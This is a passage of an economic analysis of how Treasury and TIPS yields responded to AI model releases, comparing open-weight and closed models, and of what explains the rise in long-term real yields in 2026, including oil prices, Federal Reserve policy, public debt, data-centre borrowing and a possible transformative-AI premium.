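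Andrews told MIT Sloan he had thought they might find rising growth expectations, and called the fall in yields "very, very surprising" (MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*). The article mistakenly says bond prices fell, but lower yields mean higher prices. Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers and hold back consumption, but said they had no specific evidence for this. She took the small change in short-term yields as a sign that investors expected the effects in a few years rather than immediately.

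Others drew stronger conclusions. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* cites the work as convincing evidence that markets were not acting as though transformative AI was imminent. The trade press ran the headline *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, although the work found that yields had moved. In Project Syndicate that October, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) described investors as "unconvinced" that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth.

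In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi no longer commit to that reading. They conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and that the same fall in yields could go with either lower or higher expectations of growth, depending on the economic model. This position is more defensible because the new split by Metaculus forecasts shows that yields fell most when forecasters thought progress had sped up, which makes it hard to say that slow progress disappointed investors.

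### Open-weight and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, so customers can use them only through the company that made them. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, adapt and run the model on their own computers. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, asked whether yields react the same way to these open-weight models.

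He collected 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open-weight. The open-weight group includes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, models from DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and a few from Google and OpenAI. His regression estimates daily effects separately for each group and adjusts for the general trend in yields. The table shows the total change, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

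| Bond | Open-weight releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year Treasury | −4.5 | −9.8 | 5.3 |
| Five-year Treasury | +11.6 | −19.8 | 31.4 |
| Ten-year Treasury | +12.8 | −19.5 | 32.3 |
| Thirty-year Treasury | +12.8 | −17.6 | 30.4 |
| Ten-year TIPS | +6.5 | −12.4 | 18.9 |
| Thirty-year TIPS | +6.8 | −9.6 | 16.4 |
| Corporate bonds, over 15 years | +16.2 | −14.6 | 30.8 |

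Long-term yields fell around closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose around open-weight ones. The difference is statistically significant for every bond in the table except the one-year Treasury. The rise itself is less certain, with p-values of 0.07 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.06 for thirty-year Treasuries, and in several other tests Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend.

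Open-weight models also tend to be less advanced, and many come from China. Björkegren checked whether either fact could explain the pattern. He divided the releases by leaderboard score and by distance from the best model at the time, and compared Chinese open-weight models with the rest. None of these comparisons showed a consistent difference in yields.

The direction of the Metaculus forecast made no clear difference either, although it is the most important way the 2026 paper by Andrews and Farboodi divides releases. Among closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates lean toward their result, with yields falling further when forecasts moved earlier, but he calls these estimates extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi did the reverse, adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list. Yields still fell around the encouraging releases, but the result was less significant.

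Björkegren offers several interpretations without choosing one. Open-weight models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may have to borrow to do it, whereas the big technology companies can pay for much of their investment from profits. More borrowing could push yields up even if investors expect nothing transformative. Investors might also expect open-weight models to spread the gains more widely, to produce faster growth, or to carry a greater risk of catastrophe, since anyone can remove their safeguards.

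Overlapping release dates are a reason for caution. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and its closed GPT-5 two days later, so the same weeks of trading count in both groups. Any difference in yields between the groups must therefore come from other dates. Anthropic also released a closed model, Claude Opus 4.1, on 5 August, so that date is an open-weight release in Björkegren's list and a closed one in the list that Andrews and Farboodi use.

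When Björkegren pools all 47 releases, the average change in yields is close to zero. This resolves much of the problem with the implausibly large totals. If closed models pushed yields down and open-weight models pushed them back up, investors need not have changed their forecasts much over the three years.

### Testing the rival explanations

In three economic models from 2026, good news about AI can lower yields without lowering expected growth. In one, by Kung and colleagues, faster growth makes the US government a safer borrower. They also studied 17 AI releases and found that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days and 9 over fifteen. Most of the fall came close to the release, which makes unrelated news a less likely cause.

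They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth lowers yields by 70 to 101 basis points. A fall of 9 basis points would then require investors to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points per release, or roughly 0.2 points over all 17. That is far easier to believe than a cut of 1.47 points, if yields are that sensitive to growth.

Five-year yields fell, but the price of five-year insurance against an American default barely moved. The gap between corporate and government yields does not support the theory either. Andrews and Farboodi found that it narrowed slightly, if at all, around encouraging releases and widened only around disappointing ones, perhaps because investors worried about companies that had bet heavily on AI.

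Inflation-linked bonds fit the theory better. It implies that TIPS yields should fall by no more than about 60% as much as ordinary yields. Around closed releases in Björkegren's data, the ratio is close to that limit, at 64% for ten-year bonds and 55% for thirty-year bonds. The pattern does not hold at short maturities. Andrews and Farboodi found that expected inflation over the next few years rose slightly around the encouraging releases, though not significantly, while the theory implies that it should have fallen.

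In Maresca's 2026 model, AI enriches people who own shares while other households buy bonds for safety. This could explain Björkegren's result better than the other economic models can. A closed AI model concentrates the profits in one company, while an open-weight one lets other firms and their customers share them, so only the closed one gives most households a reason to worry. Growth from either kind should improve the government's budget. But yields fall only slightly in Maresca's model, which does not match repeated falls of 10 basis points or more.

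Caballero's explanation, like Maresca's, starts with rising wealth among the owners of capital. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's stock did not clearly rise around encouraging releases, which counts slightly against both explanations. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private at the time, so their owners' gains would not appear in a stock index.

Firms want to borrow more in a boom, which should have pushed yields up instead. But a firm may delay an expensive project that it cannot undo, especially if it has just learned that the technology is changing quickly, and would then borrow less for a while.

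None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around disappointing releases. Whatever makes yields fall on good news should make them rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the encouraging ones. But the probability was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023, so these averages depend almost entirely on the first few releases.

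The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with efficient markets. If releases usually bring good news and good news lowers yields, a trader could buy long-term bonds a few weeks before each expected release and sell them afterwards. Once enough traders did this, yields would fall earlier and stop reacting to the average release. Investors may have been repeatedly surprised by AI's progress, which is quite possible over three years. In that case the pattern should fade after 2025 as they learn to expect rapid progress, which can be checked against later releases.

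## Why long-term yields rose in 2026

The argument that investors did not expect transformative AI started from very low real yields, which have since risen. Thirty-year TIPS yielded an average of −0.42% in December 2021, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and 3.28% on 2 December 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). Hope or fear of AI may have contributed to the rise. An oil shock, government borrowing and the cost of building data centres may have contributed too, and they could raise yields even if nobody expected an economic transformation.

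### Real yields and expected inflation

The TIPS yields for 2021 and 2022 in the table are monthly averages from FRED's thirty-year series and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. The ordinary yields for those months come from the Economic Report of the President's *Bond yields and interest rates, 1952–2022* (2023). Most of the January 2026 figures are the year's opening values from three pages on the data site Convex Trade, *30Y Treasury Yield in 2026*, *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* and *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*. The ten-year Treasury yield is the 23 January value from YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate (I:10YTR)*.

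| Yield, in percent | December 2021 | December 2022 | January 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury | 1.47 | 3.62 | 4.24 | 5.07 |
| Ten-year TIPS | −0.99 | 1.36 | 1.94 | 2.91 |
| Difference | 2.46 | 2.26 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
| Thirty-year Treasury | 1.85 | 3.66 | 4.86 | 5.42 |
| Thirty-year TIPS | −0.42 | 1.40 | 2.63 | 3.28 |
| Difference | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.14 |

The difference between Treasury and TIPS yields, which reflects expected inflation, has fallen slightly since 2021, so the whole rise was in real yields. In 2026 alone, the thirty-year Treasury yield rose by 0.56 percentage points and the thirty-year TIPS yield by 0.65.

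Much of the rise since 2021 came before most investors had heard of ChatGPT. In November 2022, when it was released, the ten-year real yield averaged 2.5 percentage points higher than in December 2021. Ordinary ten-year yields reached 4.98% in October 2023, which The FRED Blog attributes partly to tighter monetary policy. Yields have not followed AI's progress closely since then. In 2025, when companies released new models faster than ever, the ten-year real yield fell by more than an eighth, while the thirty-year real yield rose slightly.

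The increase in 2026 came late in the year. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.07% at the end of May, only 0.13 points more than in January. Their average yield then rose every month, from 2.18% in June to 2.64% in September, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. In August, the US Treasury auctioned thirty-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%. TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) notes that no such auction had produced a yield above 3% since October 2001. The yield on ordinary thirty-year Treasuries peaked at 5.66% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That was about a point above its low in late February.

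### Oil, war and the Federal Reserve

Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices* reports that inflation moved further from the Federal Reserve's 2% target during the war with Iran. By May, US producer prices were 6.5% higher than a year earlier, the fastest increase since November 2022. Trading Economics' *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Remains Flat* (2026) links the increase to the energy shock. When President Trump said in June that a peace agreement could be days away, oil prices fell sharply and investors worried less about rate rises. Yields were still moving with oil on 3 December, when Brent crude slipped below $95 a barrel and ten-year yields eased by about two basis points, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026).

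TIPS yields rose more than ordinary yields in 2026, whereas an inflation scare normally does the opposite. TipsWatch still attributes most of the year's rise in real yields to the inflation shock, which is consistent with this pattern if investors trusted the Federal Reserve to respond. To fight inflation, a central bank raises short-term rates by more than the rise in expected inflation. Long-term real yields then rise with expected short-term rates, while long-term inflation expectations stay the same.

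The Federal Reserve was slow to raise its main rate. In July Kevin Warsh, its new chair, announced that the rate-setting committee had voted 9 to 3 to keep the rate between 3.5% and 3.75% (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The Levy Institute, an economic research institute, accused him in a July note (2026) of leaving the bond market to slow the economy. According to the note, Warsh had pointed in June to the rise in nominal and real yields, which slows the economy without any action by the Federal Reserve. By October the upper limit of the range was 4%. At the start of December, traders expected another rise that month and three more by the middle of 2027, according to the German market report *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026).

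Monetary policy can explain more of the rise in ten-year yields than in thirty-year yields. If investors came to expect real short-term rates to be one percentage point higher for three years and then return to normal, the average expected rate would rise by 0.3 points over ten years but only 0.1 points over thirty. In 2026, ten-year yields actually rose by 0.97 points and thirty-year yields by 0.65 points.

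Ignoring compounding and the timing of interest payments, the January TIPS yields imply a real forward rate of about 3.0% for the twenty years beginning in 2036, and the December yields imply about 3.5%. A war and a few interest-rate rises should matter little by then, so something else probably raised the forward rate, perhaps a larger term premium.

### Borrowing by the government and by AI companies

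Public debt is the most obvious ordinary cause with effects that last for decades. Long-term yields rose in August amid concern about America's $40 trillion gross debt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A government that keeps issuing bonds needs more buyers, and it may have to offer a higher real return to draw them away from other investments. Fear that the government would inflate the debt away was probably not the main cause of the rise, because it should have widened the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields, and the gap narrowed.

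But the debt was already enormous in January, when the thirty-year real yield was 2.63%. For debt to explain the rise since then, investors must have become more worried about future deficits or less willing to hold long bonds. Either is plausible, but a newspaper's remark about concern over debt is weak evidence of how much that concern moved yields.

Companies were borrowing more too. Creditworthy American companies outside the financial sector sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, according to an estimate by the rating agency Fitch in a second report titled *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). That was 33%, or roughly $230 billion, more than a year earlier. Some of these companies had nothing to do with AI, but the five largest builders of data centres were expected to nearly double their investment in 2026, adding $374 billion.

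Borrowing to build a data centre can be profitable even if AI never transforms the economy. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on one and rents it to software companies for ten years, earning $1.5 billion a year after running costs and inflation. That is a return of about 8% a year, so the developer would be willing to borrow at a real rate of 5%. The project needs tenants who pay their rent for ten years, whether they sell superhuman intelligence or invoice-processing software.

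If many developers do the same, they compete with governments, home buyers and other firms for a limited amount of saving. The data-centre builders' extra investment of $374 billion is less than 2% of what the world saves in a year, but it could still raise interest rates noticeably. If a one-point rise in the real rate led people to save $400 billion more and other borrowers to invest $400 billion less, the rate would have to rise by 374/800, or nearly half a point, to free enough saving for the data centres. The two $400 billion figures are invented for the example, and if savers and other borrowers were twice as sensitive, the rise would be half as large.

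Whether the technology companies borrow or spend their own profits makes little difference to this calculation. A company that spends $50 billion of its cash on chips can't lend that money to the government or return it to shareholders who might. Unwise investments count too. The Levy Institute thinks an AI bubble is probably leading the economy towards collapse, but a useless data centre takes as much steel, electricity and saving to build as a profitable one.

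The effect on the thirty-year yield depends on how long the construction lasts. A boom that raised real rates by one point for five years would add half a point to the ten-year yield but less than 0.2 points to the thirty-year yield. A boom could explain a half-point rise in the thirty-year yield only if investors expected heavy demand for capital to continue well into the 2040s. That expectation partly overlaps with a belief that AI will change the economy a great deal.

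### Faster growth and the neutral rate

Warsh expects a great deal of AI. In his speech at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers on 28 August, he called the present a "hinge point of history" and AI "a new factor of production", according to the investment news site Trustnet. Analysts quoted by Trustnet thought a chair with these views would be less likely to counteract the effect of AI investment on real yields. Richard Clarida, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve who advises PIMCO, focused more on Warsh's comments about inflation and financial conditions, which he thought cleared the way for a rate rise in September.

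AI can give a central bank reasons to raise interest rates or to keep them low. If it makes workers more productive, firms can produce more without raising prices, which is a reason to keep rates low. But expectations of faster growth raise the neutral rate, and a central bank that ignored this would set its rate too low and cause inflation. The extra demand often comes before the extra output, because a data centre uses materials and labour for a year or two before it produces anything.

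The Ramsey rule can be used to estimate how much extra growth the rise in yields could represent. With γ = 1, a 0.65-point rise in the thirty-year real yield would mean that investors had raised their forecast of yearly growth by 0.65 points for three decades, leaving the economy about a fifth larger at the end than they had expected. With the average coefficient of 0.53 from the regressions by Chow and colleagues, the forecast would have to rise by about 1.2 points. Either increase would be remarkable by ordinary standards, but far smaller than a jump to 30% growth.

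Klein argued in August, when ten-year TIPS yielded an average of 2.40%, that real rates were too low for a sustained productivity boom. The yield has since risen by half a percentage point. This weakens his evidence but does not reverse it, because the Federal Reserve was raising rates in the same months.

Estimates of the neutral rate do not settle the matter either. Rachel's 2025 paper put the neutral rate between 0 and 1.2%. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was 3.89% at the beginning of December. Subtracting September's inflation rate of 3.7% gives a real rate of 0.2%, near the bottom of Rachel's range. Subtracting the 2.2% inflation that bond prices implied for the next five years gives 1.7%, above the range. So an official who accepted Rachel's estimate could call the same policy loose or tight, depending on the measure of inflation.

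Long-term yields are harder to reconcile with Rachel's range. Central banks can hold real rates above neutral for a few years, but not for decades, and TIPS imply a real rate of about 3.5% for the twenty years from 2036. If the neutral rate is at most 1.2%, investors must be demanding a premium of at least 2.3 percentage points for those years. If investors think the neutral rate has risen, they may agree with Warsh about AI, or they may expect governments to keep borrowing. Several estimates for the end of 2025 were well above Rachel's, and one was a little over 3%, so events in 2026 are not needed to explain a high neutral rate.

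### Days when AI danger was the news

If fear of AI were pushing yields up, they might jump on days of alarming AI news. The Citrini essay was an early example of such news, but on Monday 23 February, the first trading day after its publication, the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.08% to 4.03%. By the end of that week, real yields had reached their lowest point of the first half of the year. However, the essay described mass unemployment, and people who worry about losing their jobs have reason to buy safe bonds, which would lower yields.

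September's news is more relevant to extinction. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, and Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The average ten-year TIPS yield was 0.24 percentage points higher that month than in August. That looks like the rise Chow and colleagues would expect if lenders feared extinction, but investors were also preparing for higher interest rates after Warsh's speech. A call for a slowdown also has no clear implication for yields. It might raise them by alarming investors, or lower them by convincing investors that both the boom and the danger would come later.

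On 15 October, by contrast, yields fell when AI danger was again in the news. This was the start of six trading days in which the thirty-year yield dropped by at least 0.18 percentage points. It fell by a similar amount in the six trading days to 23 November, a period that included Anthropic's stock market listing and heavy losses in AI shares. Investors may have moved money from shares into government bonds both times, which they could have done whether their fear of AI rose, fell or stayed the same.

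Even a clear response would be hard to see in one day's trading. If a warning persuaded every investor that the chance of extinction within ten years was 2% instead of 1%, the ten-year Treasury yield should rise by 0.10 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by about 0.03. The ten-year yield rose by more than that, 0.13 points, on 1 December, when market reports mentioned higher oil prices and a recovery in AI shares. Studies of AI model releases average over dozens of dates to reduce the effect of unrelated daily movements, but even their results are disputed.

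### How much could be a transformative-AI premium

If every other influence on yields had stayed constant in 2026, the whole increase of 0.97 points at ten years and 0.65 points at thirty could be a premium for transformative AI. In the 2023 model by Chow and colleagues, the thirty-year increase would correspond to a 10% to 20% chance that the technology arrives by 2043. The premium could exceed the observed increase if some other force, such as greater demand for safe assets, pulled yields down at the same time.

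But other influences did not stay constant. If monetary policy contributed 0.3 points at ten years and 0.1 at thirty, as in the earlier example, about 0.67 and 0.55 points remain. Government borrowing, data centres and hopes of modestly faster growth could each explain part of that remainder. A transformative-AI premium of a few tenths of a point is plausible, and so is a premium of zero. Attributing the entire rise to AI is much less plausible, because it would mean that an oil shock, a change in monetary policy and a surge in borrowing had no net effect on yields.

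The yield curve offers no sign that investors agree on when transformative AI will arrive. On 2 December, TIPS implied real rates of about 2.7% for the first five years, 3.1% for the next five, 3.4% for the ten after that and 3.6% for the final ten. If investors had seen a 10% chance of extinction or boundless wealth, with that chance concentrated in five years in the early 2030s, the rate for those years should have been about two percentage points higher than the rates for the years before and after. The smooth increase rules out a widely shared expectation of that kind, unless something else offset it. Investors may still have seen a smaller chance, or one spread over many years.

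The same yield can have very different explanations. With time preference of 1% and γ = 1, investors would require a thirty-year real yield of 3.28% if they expected growth of 2.28% a year and ignored AI. If the normal rate is instead 1.2%, the top of Rachel's range, there are 2.08 points left to explain. Those points could be an ordinary premium for holding long bonds, or they could reflect up to a 46% chance that money will become worthless within thirty years.

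Real yields have also been this high for reasons unrelated to hopes of a boom. In November 2008, during the US financial crisis, ten-year TIPS yielded an average of 2.89%, almost exactly as much as in December 2026.
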